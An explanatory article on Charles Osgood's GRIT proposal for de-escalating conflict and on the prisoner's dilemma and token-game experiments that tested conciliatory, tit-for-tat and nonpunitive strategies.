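# Experimental evidence on graduated reciprocation and unilateral concessions

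## Osgood's proposal and the games used to test it

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for de-escalating a conflict between two hostile parties who cannot or will not negotiate an end to it. One side announces a small concession, carries it out, and invites the other to reciprocate. The first side continues making concessions for a while even if the other does not respond. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, devised GRIT for the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He described it in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), a report from his institute, and then in the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

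Governments rarely tried the idea. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) counted only one sustained attempt, the exchange of gestures between Kennedy and Khrushchev from June to November 1963. He wrote that most of the experimentation had happened in psychology laboratories. There, participants played simple games against an opponent who followed GRIT or a rival policy, and the experimenter counted how often the participants cooperated in return.

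### An arms race in reverse

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral of mutual fear. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he argued that each belligerent step provokes another from the other side, and that each exchange confirms both sides' picture of the other as a bogeyman. He saw little point in disarmament talks in that atmosphere, but he found hope in how quickly and reliably each side copied the other, because friendly moves might be copied too.

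Osgood's evidence for this in 1961 was thin. He pointed to a Soviet gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, followed by Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had stopped. He said the "editorial images" of both countries had changed markedly afterwards, but this was a change in tone, and neither side had given up any weapons.

Osgood called the psychology behind the spiral "psycho-logic". He argued that people easily process statements that fit together and struggle with ones that clash. They reason that if we are good, the enemy must be bad, so sending troops to a friendly country on the other side's border seems acceptable when we do it and dastardly when they do. He thought stress makes this worse because anxious people fall back on their most habitual responses when they most need a new one.

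Osgood also noticed that deliberate escalation had most of the structure he wanted. A government that escalates acts on its own initiative, in graduated steps, and each step pushes the opponent to reply. He proposed keeping this structure but using it to lower tension instead of raising it, and called the result "an arms race in reverse" (the 1962 book, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987). *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, opens with a related remark by Mulford Sibley that the arms race was itself a long series of unilateral steps and that no international agreement had produced it. An objection to unilateral action as such would therefore also apply to the arms race.

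In the 1961 talk, Osgood suggested, as a working definition, that a unilateral initiative is military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a template for an equivalent action. For example, he said, the United States could withdraw from some foreign bases, or it could make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not mean to strike first.

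Osgood's proposal depends on the assumption that the other side is arming out of fear. A fearful country has reason to relax when the threat shrinks, but one that hopes to win will take the concession and give nothing back. Osgood did not claim to know which motive drove the Soviet Union, and much of the detail in his rules is meant to limit the harm if the assumption was wrong.

### The rules

The 1983 article gives ten rules and a reason for each. Four protect the initiator, three are meant to bring about a reply, and three show that the initiative is genuine. In condensed form they run:

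1. Keep the ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Osgood treated the deterrent as a secure base from which to take limited risks.
2. Keep enough conventional force to meet aggression with a graded response. Begin in the regions of least tension and work toward the tense ones.
3. Fit the size of each step to the reply. Enlarge the steps as the other side reciprocates; if it does not, go on with steps of about the same risk.
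4. Vary the steps in kind and place. This avoids weakening any one position, and it leaves the opponent more ways to respond.
5. Make a sincere intent to reduce tension plain from the beginning, and do not mix in threats, because threats and promises each destroy the credibility of the other.
6. Announce each step publicly, some time before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy. The announcement shapes how the opponent reads the act.
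7. Invite a reply in some form without dictating which. A precise demand carries an implied threat of retaliation.
8. Carry out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
9. Continue for a considerable period even if no reply comes.
10. Make the steps unambiguous and open to verification.

Osgood's seventh rule rests on his psychological claim that nothing makes an opponent more conciliatory than voluntarily reciprocating. Experimenters can test this claim. If it is right, a concession won by a demand should improve later relations less than an identical one given freely.

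The third and ninth rules are compatible, although one ties the steps to the reply and the other tells the initiator to carry on without one. If the other side does not reply, the initiator keeps taking steps but does not make them larger. Osgood does not specify when to give up. He says only "a considerable period", so anyone who turns GRIT into a laboratory strategy has to pick a number.

Laboratory versions of GRIT often add a rule that if the other side exploits a concession, the player retaliates, but no more heavily than the offence. Osgood's list only implies this rule. His first two rules preserve the means of retaliating, and the second includes an appropriately graded response to aggression. But Osgood doesn't specify when to use those means while the initiatives are running, and his fifth rule is against mixing threats with conciliation. An experiment that supports "GRIT with measured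 retaliation" is therefore testing a slightly tougher policy than the one Osgood wrote down.

The list also changed over time. Under the 1962 version, as quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, the opponent was to be unable to predict the kind, place and time of an initiative before its announcement. The ten rules of 1983 omit this condition. Under the 1962 version, the initiator was also to persist through tension-raising events elsewhere. The nonproliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood observes that by 1980 Osgood put much more weight on protecting the initiator in case the other side defects. She also cites an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a partner who was trustworthy on small matters will remain so on large ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows as the steps get larger.

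A second difficulty is the size of the steps. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), summarises Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough to leave security intact, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These requirements conflict, because a hostile government could also take a step that gives up almost nothing, so such a step reveals little about intentions.

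### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the early experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, ran many of them. Deutsch (1966), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, gives the payoffs his group used. Players chose green to cooperate or red to defect. Each cell of the table lists the player's own points first.

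| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | +10, +10 | −20, +20 |
| **Player defects** | +20, −20 | −10, −10 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 20 points and cooperating earns 10. If the other defects, defecting loses 10 points and cooperating loses 20. Defecting is therefore always worth 10 points more, but the other's choice matters far more than one's own, because a player gains 30 points whenever the other switches from defecting to cooperating. Cooperating thus means giving up 10 points so that the other gets 30 more. Deutsch's group sometimes presented the game in this form, with a green choice that gave the player 10 points and the other nothing, and a red choice that gave the player 20 points and took 30 from the other. Although the payoffs were identical, players responded differently to the same opponent under different layouts,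 which is a reason not to read too much into any single cooperation rate.

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played once, but does over many rounds, because a choice in one round may change what the other player does in the next. Two players who always cooperate earn 10 each per round. If they take turns exploiting each other, they average zero, and if both defect, each loses 10.

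In the loose analogy with an arms race, defecting stands for building weapons and cooperating for holding back. A player in this game can defect out of fear, to avoid the −20, or out of greed, to get the +20, and the recorded choice is the same either way. Deutsch's group separated the two motives by asking players what they expected the other to do, and used "exploitation" for defecting while expecting the other to cooperate. In one of the analyses in the 1966 report, players who expected defection defected 78 per cent of the time, while those who expected cooperation still defected 49 per cent of the time. Expectations therefore mattered a good deal, as Osgood's account would suggest, but fear did not explain all of the defection.

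That second figure partly reflects the game's payoffs, which reward exploitation. A government that prefers mutual restraint to a lead is in a position closer to the stag hunt, in which each player prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone but is afraid of cooperating alone. Later experimenters studied that case. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test of GRIT than Osgood's diagnosis calls for.

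### The programmed opponent

When two real people play each other, each reacts to the other, so a researcher who sees cooperation rise cannot easily tell who caused it. Experimenters therefore use a programmed opponent, whose moves follow a rule they have fixed. The subject believes he is playing another player, but an accomplice or a prepared schedule supplies the replies. Researchers can then attribute differences between groups of subjects to the rule.

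Deutsch describes a typical design. Each subject played 120 rounds in four blocks of 30 and believed he had a new partner in each block. In one block the partner cooperated in every round (unconditional cooperation, termed "unconditional benevolence" in the 1966 report and a pacifist strategy in other early papers). In another the partner played tit-for-tat, repeating the subject's choice from the previous round; the usual form of this strategy opens with cooperation. A third partner always defected, and the fourth was another real subject. The experimenters rotated the order of the blocks across subjects so that the effect of a partner's place in the sequence would not be mistaken for an effect of his strategy.

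The method allows a clean comparison of how the target responds to different strategies, but it does not test whether a government could stick to a strategy under pressure at home, which Osgood expected to be a serious obstacle. It also fixes the size of every concession, because cooperating in one round is the same act as cooperating in any other. Osgood's rules about graduated and varied steps therefore have no counterpart unless the experimenter builds a richer game.

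### Ten rounds worked through

In a simple example, the GRIT player cooperates in the first two rounds whatever the other player does, then copies the other's previous move. He therefore makes one more attempt at cooperation than a tit-for-tat player before giving up.

Against an opponent who always defects, the unconditional cooperator loses 20 points in each of the ten rounds and ends at −200. Tit-for-tat loses 20 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, ending at −110. The GRIT player loses 20 in two rounds and 10 in the other eight, ending at −120, which is 10 points lower than tit-for-tat because of the one extra round of cooperation.

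Suppose an opponent defects in the first round, perhaps from suspicion, and then copies the other player's previous move. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round one, then copies the defection in round two while the opponent copies the earlier cooperation. They swap again in round three and keep alternating between −20 and +20, so each has 0 after ten rounds. Neither wants a feud, but because both copy and they started with different moves, one of them defects in every round for as long as the game lasts. A GRIT player cooperates again in round two despite the first defection, while the opponent copies his opening cooperation. Both cooperate from then on, and the GRIT player ends with −20 plus nine times 10, which is +70.

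| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects once, then copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | −200 | +70 |
| Tit-for-tat | −110 | 0 |
| GRIT, two tries | −120 | +70 |
| Always defect | −100 | −100 |

The extra try loses 10 points against the incorrigible opponent and gains 70 against the suspicious one. If those are the only possibilities, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting the suspicious one is above one in eight. For an even number of rounds *n* larger than two, the threshold is 1/(*n* − 2), so the chance must be above one in two in a game of four rounds, but only above one in a hundred in a game of 102 rounds. This is a simple version of Osgood's case for persistence, and it holds only if the initiator can withstand the first losses.

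The table does not show how each strategy affects the other player's incentive to defect. Against unconditional cooperation, the other player earns 200 points by always defecting and 100 by always cooperating. Constant defection earns −70 against tit-for-tat and −40 against the GRIT player, both far worse than cooperating. But a player who defects only in the first round and then cooperates earns 110 points against the GRIT player, compared with 80 against tit-for-tat. The GRIT player's forgiveness therefore lets a game recover from an early mistake, but it also gives the other player a slight advantage from defecting once at the start. Experiments are needed to find out which effect matters more with real people, who do not behave like either of the two opponents in the table.

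### What an experiment must keep apart

GRIT involves a pattern of moves and statements about those moves, made by a party whose past behavior may also matter. A study that varies the moves, the statements and the party's history together can show that the combination works, but not why.

The pattern of moves is the easiest part to isolate, because the experimenter can run the same game without messages and change only the program that sets the opponent's moves. To test the words, the experimenter keeps the moves identical and varies only the message, which may be absent, a general statement of intent, a conditional offer or an invitation. Osgood expected words alone to do little. In the 1961 talk, as The Harvard Crimson reports it, he insisted that the other side would misunderstand them until deeds made them clear. An announcement followed by a matching move is therefore a different treatment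 from the same announcement followed by a defection.

Osgood wrote for two powers with years of hostility behind them, and the early games were most likely to leave out this history. A subject who sits down to a new game has no grievance against the partner. Deutsch's group addressed this with a strategy they called the Reformed Sinner. For the first 15 rounds of a richer game, which allowed attack and defence as well as cooperation, the accomplice played threateningly and aggressively. In round 16 he abruptly disarmed. From then on he either rewarded the subject even when attacked or protected himself without hitting back. Other subjects met an accomplice who had followed one of these gentler policies from the start, so the experimenters could compare the same conduct with and without a hostile past.

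Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, varied the opponent's behavior before conciliation more finely. Sixty women played a modified prisoner's dilemma in which they could threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty and impose it. The opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Although the promises were the same, women whose penalties had met with equal retaliation cooperated more in the first block of rounds with promises than women who had lost 5 or 20 points. This lends some support to measured retaliation as a preparation for conciliation.

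## Experiments with opponents who always cooperate, copy or retaliate

The simplest test of a conciliatory policy leaves out the announcements and the history of hostility and varies only the opponent's rule. In a study of how power and strategy affect trust between people, Solomon (1960) ran a prisoner's dilemma with three programmed opponents, one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that matched the subject's behavior. Keiffer and Deutsch report in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* that Solomon's subjects cooperated most with the opponent that matched them and little with the other two.

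Solomon's subjects also had the most favorable attitude toward the opponent who matched them. They thought better of someone who answered defection with defection than of someone who put up with it, whereas Osgood hoped that generosity would improve each side's view of the other.

Keiffer and Deutsch cite several more studies from 1958 to 1965 in which players took advantage of unconditional cooperation, including Shure, Meeker and Hansford's *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (1965). Keiffer and Deutsch say the finding holds only if the player wants either to earn as much as he can or to beat the other. Experimenters often gave players such an aim. Keiffer and Deutsch, for example, told their subjects to "make as much money as you can".

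### Three partners in six games

Keiffer and Deutsch tested whether any one strategy leads others to cooperate however the experimenter lays out the game. They recruited 192 people aged 18 to 55 in New York from Teachers College and from Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union. In each round, each subject wrote down his choice, what he expected the other player to choose, and what he thought the other player expected of him. He then set a switch to green (cooperate) or red (defect). Points were worth a cent each. The instructions left out words such as "game", "opponent" and "partner" that might have suggested rivalry or teamwork.

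All six games had the payoffs given in the previous section or a close equivalent. One used the standard matrix for two people, another adapted it for three people, and a third had two groups of three play each other. The other three split the same payoffs into what a choice gave the player and what it gave the other person, and these parts add up to the standard matrix.

The table shows the average number of cooperative choices in 30 rounds against each programmed partner. The labels "gift", "sacrifice" and "harm" are descriptive and do not come from Keiffer and Deutsch.

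| Game | Cooperating gives self / other | Defecting gives self / other | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | depends on both | depends on both | 17.2 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| Three people | depends on all | depends on all | 16.0 | 17.8 | 9.6 |
| Two groups of three | depends on both | depends on both | 10.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
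| Gift layout | 0 / +10 | +10 / −20 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Sacrifice layout | −10 / +20 | 0 / −10 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Harm layout | +10 / 0 | +20 / −30 | 26.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation in five of the six games. In the gift and sacrifice layouts, the partner who always cooperated got less cooperation than the one who always defected. Subjects' written expectations suggest that they were exploiting the unconditional cooperator. Outside the harm layout, the subjects who defected while expecting cooperation did so most often against that partner and least often against tit-for-tat.

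In the standard matrix, subjects' cooperation differed more by opponent as play went on. Subjects who met tit-for-tat cooperated in 2.3 of the first five rounds and 4.0 of the last five. Cooperation rose only from 2.8 to 3.0 against the unconditional cooperator and fell from 2.2 to 0.3 against the constant defector. Subjects seem to have learned from playing tit-for-tat that cooperating was to their advantage, but they did not learn this from playing the unconditional cooperator.

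These averages are imprecise. Each subject met four partners in turn, and how one partner treated him affected how he played with the next, even though he believed they were different people. Keiffer and Deutsch therefore analysed only the first 30 rounds, which left six subjects (or six groups) for each average. The variance they report implies a standard error of about 4.4 rounds for the difference between two averages, so chance could easily produce tit-for-tat's 4.5-round lead over unconditional cooperation in the standard matrix.

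Across the five games in the main analysis (all but the three-person one), subjects averaged 16.3 cooperative choices against tit-for-tat, 13.6 against the unconditional cooperator and 8.0 against the constant defector. The pooled data give only weak evidence that tit-for-tat elicits more cooperation than unconditional cooperation, since the difference is 2.7 rounds with a standard error of about 2. Leaving out the harm layout raises the difference to 6.5 rounds, about three times its standard error, but that means dropping a game after seeing its result. Subjects also cooperated more with tit-for-tat than with a real human partner (16 rounds against 12), but that difference was not significant either.

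Keiffer and Deutsch's data support the conclusions that constant defection draws little cooperation and that the value of unconditional cooperation varies greatly with how people see the payoffs. The interaction between strategy and game, which tests the second conclusion, was significant at the 1 per cent level.

### Why unconditional cooperation fails, and where it works

Keiffer and Deutsch attribute the failure to the information a strategy gives. A partner who always cooperates rewards whatever the subject starts out doing, so the subject has no reason to change. In the standard matrix, individual subjects cooperated with such a partner between 1 and 30 times in 30 rounds. Tit-for-tat gives a lasting reward only for cooperation, and five of the six subjects who met it in that game cooperated at least 19 times. The sixth cooperated once, which suggests that some players do not respond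 to incentives of this size.

On this account, unconditional cooperation strengthens whatever inclination the other side already has. That would explain the results in the harm layout, where every subject who met the unconditional cooperator cooperated in at least 17 of the 30 rounds, and three of the six cooperated in all of them. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that this layout made defection look greedy because it showed the player how much his gain harmed the other. Subjects therefore began by cooperating, and their partner's steady cooperation encouraged them to continue.

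Tit-for-tat did only half as well in the harm layout. Keiffer and Deutsch guess that when a subject gave in to temptation once and the partner copied him, he concluded that greed was acceptable, whereas if the partner kept cooperating, the lapse looked out of place. They admit that they have no data to support this. If they are right, punishing every lapse can do damage when the other side was already inclined to behave well, because the punishment lowers the standard for both.

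An unconditional cooperator may also look foolish. Deutsch's 1967 status report describes an experiment in which Yakov Epstein had each subject choose between earning 20 cents while another player received an electric shock and giving up the money to spare him. The other player, who was fictitious, promised always to choose green, the sparing option, and asked the subject to do the same. Epstein varied whether the subject liked the other player, by making their opinions more or less similar, and whether the subject expected a loud tone as a penalty for taking the money.

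Subjects who liked the other player and faced no penalty spared him least, 4.8 times on average, compared with 10.0 times for those who liked him and did face one. During the session, the subjects who faced no penalty also came to think him less intelligent, and their rating moved from 17 to 31 on a scale from 1 (extremely intelligent) to 61 (extremely unintelligent). Subjects who expected the penalty tone did not lower their opinion of him. Deutsch suggests that people who had taken advantage of him without being penalized needed to justify it, and did so by deciding he was stupid.

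The evidence for the idea of a foolish victim is weak. Each condition had ten subjects, and the explanation came after Epstein's hypotheses had failed. The idea also does not predict that subjects who disliked the player and faced no penalty would spare him most often, 11.5 times. Still, an initiator who relies on goodwill has reason to worry that being exploited may lower the other side's respect for him as well as his score.

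Meeker and Shure (1969), in *Pacifist bargaining tactics*, examined how outsiders influence encounters with a pacifist, and Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, tested eight variables together. In Reychler's experiment, pacifism reduced violence and exploitation most when the human distance between the two parties was small and the opponent was well informed about the pacifist's intentions. It also helped if the opponent had to justify his behavior afterward, or if a third party who took sides was present. Men and women were equally violent, but women more often ended in stalemate, which left both them and the pacifist worse off.

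The eight variables together accounted for more than half of the opponents' behavior. One of the two strongest predictors was the opponent's image of the pacifist, which fits the worry about looking foolish. The other was demand characteristics, the cues subjects use to work out how they are supposed to behave in an experiment. A subject given an attack button may assume that the experimenter wants him to use it. Some of the exploitation in the early studies may therefore have come from the laboratory setting, and a government facing a real rival would be responding to quite different expectations.

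Osgood's rules differ from unconditional cooperation where that strategy fails. He wanted the initiator to announce its intentions, keep its deterrent and make larger concessions only if the other side reciprocated. Evidence that people exploit a silent player who never defends himself therefore does not count directly against GRIT, though it does count against the part of Osgood's argument that relies on generosity alone to change the other side's behavior.

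### Defending without hitting back

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can protect himself only by defecting, which also takes 30 points from the other player. Tit-for-tat therefore punishes and protects in the same move, so its success does not show which of the two an initiator needs. This limitation matters for arms policy because a state can often protect itself without punishing its opponent, for instance by strengthening its air defences.

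Deutsch, Epstein, Donnah Canavan and Peter Gumpert (1967), in *Strategies of inducing cooperation*, used a richer game that did separate them. In each round a player could act altruistically, cooperatively, individualistically, defensively or aggressively. The true subject faced an accomplice of the experimenters, and they were interested in people who did not cooperate steadily from the beginning. Deutsch sets out the accomplice's rules in the 1966 status report:

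| Strategy | Reply to a threat or attack | Reply to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the Other Cheek | Does something that rewards the subject | Cooperates |
| Nonpunitive | Protects himself | Cooperates |
| Deterrent | Threatens, and counter-attacks if attacked | Cooperates |

The Deterrent accomplice answered every uncooperative act, including purely defensive ones, with a threat. The Nonpunitive accomplice reciprocated all behavior except threats and attacks. In the two Reformed Sinner conditions, the accomplice disarmed and then followed either the Turn the Other Cheek or the Nonpunitive rule.

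The Nonpunitive strategy drew the most cooperation. Keiffer and Deutsch relay Deutsch's explanation that the best strategy neither returns hostility nor lets an attacker benefit from it. Turn the Other Cheek does not return hostility, but it rewards an attacker. A counter-attack can keep the subject from benefiting from hostility, but it gives him a grievance and perhaps a reason to fear for his own safety.

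This result refines the usual account of tit-for-tat. It may be enough for the other side to find that aggression gains it nothing, without being punished for it. The result also narrows the advice that seemed to follow from Lindskold and colleagues' work on equal retaliation. Their simulated opponent could only take points back or absorb the penalty, whereas Deutsch's accomplice could shield himself.

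Deutsch's group soon repeated the experiment because they saw several faults in it. Men and women were unevenly distributed across the conditions. The experimenters had discarded many subjects who cooperated so readily that they never triggered the strategy they were supposed to face. The first version also had no Reformed Sinner who turned to deterrence. The investigators suspected they had influenced the results, which matched their expectations very closely, so they automated the procedure and nearly eliminated contact with the subjects.

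According to Deutsch's 1967 report, the second experiment gave very similar results, except that Turn the Other Cheek did less well after a hostile beginning than it had in the first. That condition is the closest to Osgood's problem, in which a party with a record of aggression suddenly becomes generous. Men and women differed little in their reactions. The similarity between the experiments is encouraging because the second removed the most obvious way for the experimenters to produce the answer they wanted.

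Even so, the Reformed Sinner is a crude version of Osgood's initiator. He disarmed in a single round, whereas Osgood wanted a series of small steps, announced in advance. The subject also had only 15 rounds of bad experience, a short history compared with the Cold War. The experiment still suggests that if the other side attacks after a conciliatory turn, protecting oneself is safer than sending more gifts.

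### How dependable the copying has to be

Real reciprocators are unreliable. A government may miss a concession, respond late, or be unable to respond because of a domestic dispute. The payoffs in Deutsch's matrix show how much unreliability a strategy of reciprocation can tolerate.

Suppose the partner copies the player's last move with probability *p* and does the opposite otherwise. If the player cooperates, the partner will cooperate in the next round with probability *p*. If he defects, that probability is 1 − *p*. Cooperating therefore raises the chance of a cooperative reply by 2*p* − 1. A cooperative reply is worth 30 points more than a defection, and cooperating costs 10 points. A player who cares only about his own score should cooperate when

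30 × (2*p* − 1) > 10, which means *p* > 2/3.

A player's best reply to a partner who copies 70 per cent of the time is to cooperate in every round except the last. If the partner copies only 60 per cent of the time, the best reply is to defect in every round.

*Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* tests whether people react to differences in an opponent's strategy. Its subjects played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer that followed one of two strategies. Some received a hint about the computer's possible strategy, and others received no information. With or without the hint, cooperation varied as rational calculation predicts, both between subjects and within individual subjects' play. But the hint also raised cooperation when cooperating was a losing policy.

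Unexpectedly, subjects who learned something about how the other side might behave became more cooperative than their own interest required. This is weak evidence, relevant to GRIT, that information about a strategy can affect cooperation in ways that the moves alone do not. Later experimenters tested this idea by adding messages to the game.

### What people do when nobody programs them

A programmed opponent can keep cooperating through any number of defections, but few subjects do. Deutsch's 1966 report includes an analysis of how well the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma predicted a player's next choice. Players who had cooperated while the other defected cooperated again in 29 per cent of cases. The figure was 38 per cent when they expected the other player to cooperate in the next round and 23 per cent when they expected another defection.

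After mutual defection, players took the initiative by cooperating 21 per cent of the time. After mutual cooperation, they cooperated 55 per cent of the time. Osgood's policy requires a government to move first out of a deadlock and to continue after a rebuff, and most of these players did neither. These results suggest that a government would need some deliberate commitment to see the policy through, but they do not show that the policy is ineffective.

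Santa Barbara (1972) studied how real pairs settle into cooperation or conflict. The thesis separates the early, unsettled period of a game from the stable pattern that follows, so that it can describe the strategies that lead to each outcome. Observing pairs cannot establish cause and effect, however, since some may succeed only because both members were already inclined to cooperate.

A strategy's effect may also depend on who faces it. O'Grady, in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that women cooperated more with a partner whose choices did not depend on theirs, while men cooperated more with one whose choices did. Men also cooperated more when they believed the partner was a human rather than a machine. Deutsch's replication found few sex differences in a different game, so O'Grady's contrast may be specific to the setting. The machine result is a reason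 for caution about any study whose subjects guessed that their opponent was a program.

### Playing for pennies and for dollars

The most damaging early criticism of this research was that subjects had too little at stake. The psychologists Philip Gallo and Charles McClintock argued in 1965 that subjects playing for trivial sums get bored with long runs of cooperation and start competing to beat the other player. They also suspected that many subjects did not understand the game until they had settled into competing. If they were right, the low rates of cooperation in these studies would be weak evidence of how people behave when they have something to lose.

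In *The Effect of Incentive Magnitude on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1967) had 100 subjects play in pairs for 20 rounds. Each player gained 1 for mutual cooperation and lost 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 and the cooperator lost 2. Ten pairs played for imaginary dollars. The other pairs played for real money, with one unit worth a cent, five cents, ten cents or a dollar. Subjects in the real-dollar condition put ten one-dollar bills in their pockets before they began.

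Players cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds for imaginary dollars, about 38 per cent at the lowest real stakes and about 31 per cent at the three higher ones. The average pair lost $14.80 when playing for real dollars and $3.00 when playing for imaginary ones. The differences among the four real-money conditions were not significant, but the difference between real and imaginary dollars was. The 1966 status report swaps the real and imaginary columns, which contradicts both its own text and the later paper. Cooperation declined over the 20 rounds in every condition, by about half in the real-dollar games.

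Gumpert and colleagues conceded that urging the imaginary-dollar subjects to treat the money as important may have led them to think the experimenter valued high earnings, and so raised their cooperation artificially. They had also recruited the imaginary-dollar and real-dollar subjects a year after the others and in a different way. Despite these problems, the original criticism fails because larger real stakes did not increase cooperation.

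In other games, money did make people more cooperative. In Gallo's 1966 experiment, which used a game similar to one about trucks sharing a road, people cooperated much more for a sizeable real sum than for imaginary money. Deutsch reported in 1967 that bargainers in a joint study by European and American laboratories were also more cooperative for money than for points. The sites differed widely, and the American sites differed among themselves as much as the nations did.

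The effect of money therefore seems to depend on the game. In the bargaining study, two people could talk and agree on how to divide a sum, and real money gave them a reason to reach an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Gumpert and colleagues, the players could not communicate, and real money made the loss from trusting the wrong person more painful. Their experiment also had real subjects play each other, so the data cannot show whether higher stakes would change the ranking of tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and nonpunitive defence.

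## Direct tests of Osgood's proposal

The two-choice prisoner's dilemma leaves no room for small concessions, so the first researchers to test Osgood's ideas in the laboratory built games with more choices. *Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964) offered one such game as a research tool. Marc Pilisuk was a psychologist at the University of Michigan, where his colleague Anatol Rapoport applied mathematics to the study of conflict. A year later, *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, reported how 64 pairs of male students played a game of this kind.

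### Twenty missiles or twenty factories

Each player sat at a board holding 20 tokens, white on one side and blue on the other, with the white sides up. On each play he turned over as many as he liked, and the experimenter then passed him a note with the other player's choice. For half the pairs, the tokens were plain poker chips. For the other half, the white side showed a missile and the blue side a factory, and the instructions described an arms race.

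A player's payoff was twice the number of tokens the other player turned over, minus the number he turned over himself. If both turned over all 20, each earned 20 units. If one turned over all 20 and the other none, the first lost 20 and the second gained 40. If neither turned over any, both got nothing. A unit was worth a fifth of a cent, so two players who cooperated fully each earned four cents per play, or $2.20 over the 55 plays of the session.

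This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because turning over a token always loses the player one unit, whatever the other does. But a cautious player can now start by turning over two tokens, which puts only two units at risk, whereas full disarmament risks 20. The player gains overall from a concession if the other player responds by turning over more than half as many extra tokens. That is a somewhat stronger reply than an initiator needs in Deutsch's game, where one-third as strong would be enough. Pilisuk's game also reproduces the conflict over the size of steps that Bunn described, since a two-token gesture gives the other player only four units and could easily go unnoticed.

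After a few dozen plays, most pairs in such games settle into steady cooperation or steady defection and rarely leave it, which researchers call lock-in. Pilisuk and colleagues classified each pair by its last five plays. In Dove pairs, both players turned over at least 15 tokens on every play and averaged at least 17. In Hawk pairs, neither player turned over more than five tokens in any of those plays, and both averaged under three. The rest were Mugwumps, an old American word for fence-sitters. The session produced 26 Dove, 17 Hawk and 21 Mugwump pairs.

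### What the early plays predicted

Pilisuk and colleagues first tested whether the players' traits and attitudes explained how they played. They found no significant difference between the three groups in self-acceptance, tolerance for ambiguity, internationalism or two kinds of risk-taking. One committed internationalist, an active supporter of disarmament, played treacherously throughout, explaining that he felt he ought to disarm but could not resist the chance to make a killing. Pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well became Doves more often, but the investigators found this only after the planned comparisons had shown no significant differences, and the analysis leaves out 19 of the 64 pairs.

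The arms-race labels made no difference to the final count of Doves, Hawks and Mugwumps. This gives mild support for applying abstract games to arms races, though pictures of missiles on poker chips are a weak substitute for the fear in a real one.

The pace of the decision mattered. Every pair played 40 short games, in which each player chose in one move, and 15 long games, in which each player chose over 20 moves, turning at most two tokens per move. In the long game, players could turn tokens back and saw only each other's final position, so it was strategically identical to the short one. Yet pairs who began with the long game became Doves significantly more often.

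Osgood wanted concessions to be gradual so that the opponent could watch each step and learn from it. In the long game the opponent did not see the steps, so gradualness must have affected the player making the concessions. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the situation. They also acknowledged more mundane explanations. Players may have been bored, or a player who starts fully armed and has 20 chances to act will probably disarm a little.

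The best predictor of a pair's outcome was its first few plays.

| First five plays | Doves (26 pairs) | Hawks (17 pairs) | Mugwumps (21 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens turned over per player per play | 8.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Pairs in which exactly one player turned over more than half his tokens | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs in which one player turned over at least 25 more tokens than the other in total | 7 | 2 | 3 |

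On average, both players in a Dove pair were generous. Even the less cooperative one turned over 6.6 tokens a play, compared with 5.6 for the more cooperative member of a Hawk pair. But the second row of the table gives some support to Osgood. In 14 pairs, one player was clearly more cooperative than the other at the start, and ten of those pairs (71 per cent) became Doves, compared with 16 of the other 50 (32 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred tries. The third row, which covers nearly the same measure, shows a much weaker difference in the same direction that could easily be due to chance.

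Pilisuk and colleagues then examined the early plays one by one, counting a cooperative gesture whenever a player turned over ten or more tokens. Simultaneous gestures were rare, but a pair that made even one was likely to become a Dove pair. One-sided gestures were more common than simultaneous ones in all three groups. Hawk players made some in the first five plays, got no response and mostly stopped. Many Mugwump players began making them in plays six to ten, but usually only one member of a pair did so. In Dove pairs, both players tended to make gestures early on.

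Pairs could also recover from exploitation if it had happened to both players. During the first five plays, Dove pairs were the only ones in which it was common for both members to have lost one unequal play and won another. By plays six to ten, the two members were making similar choices.

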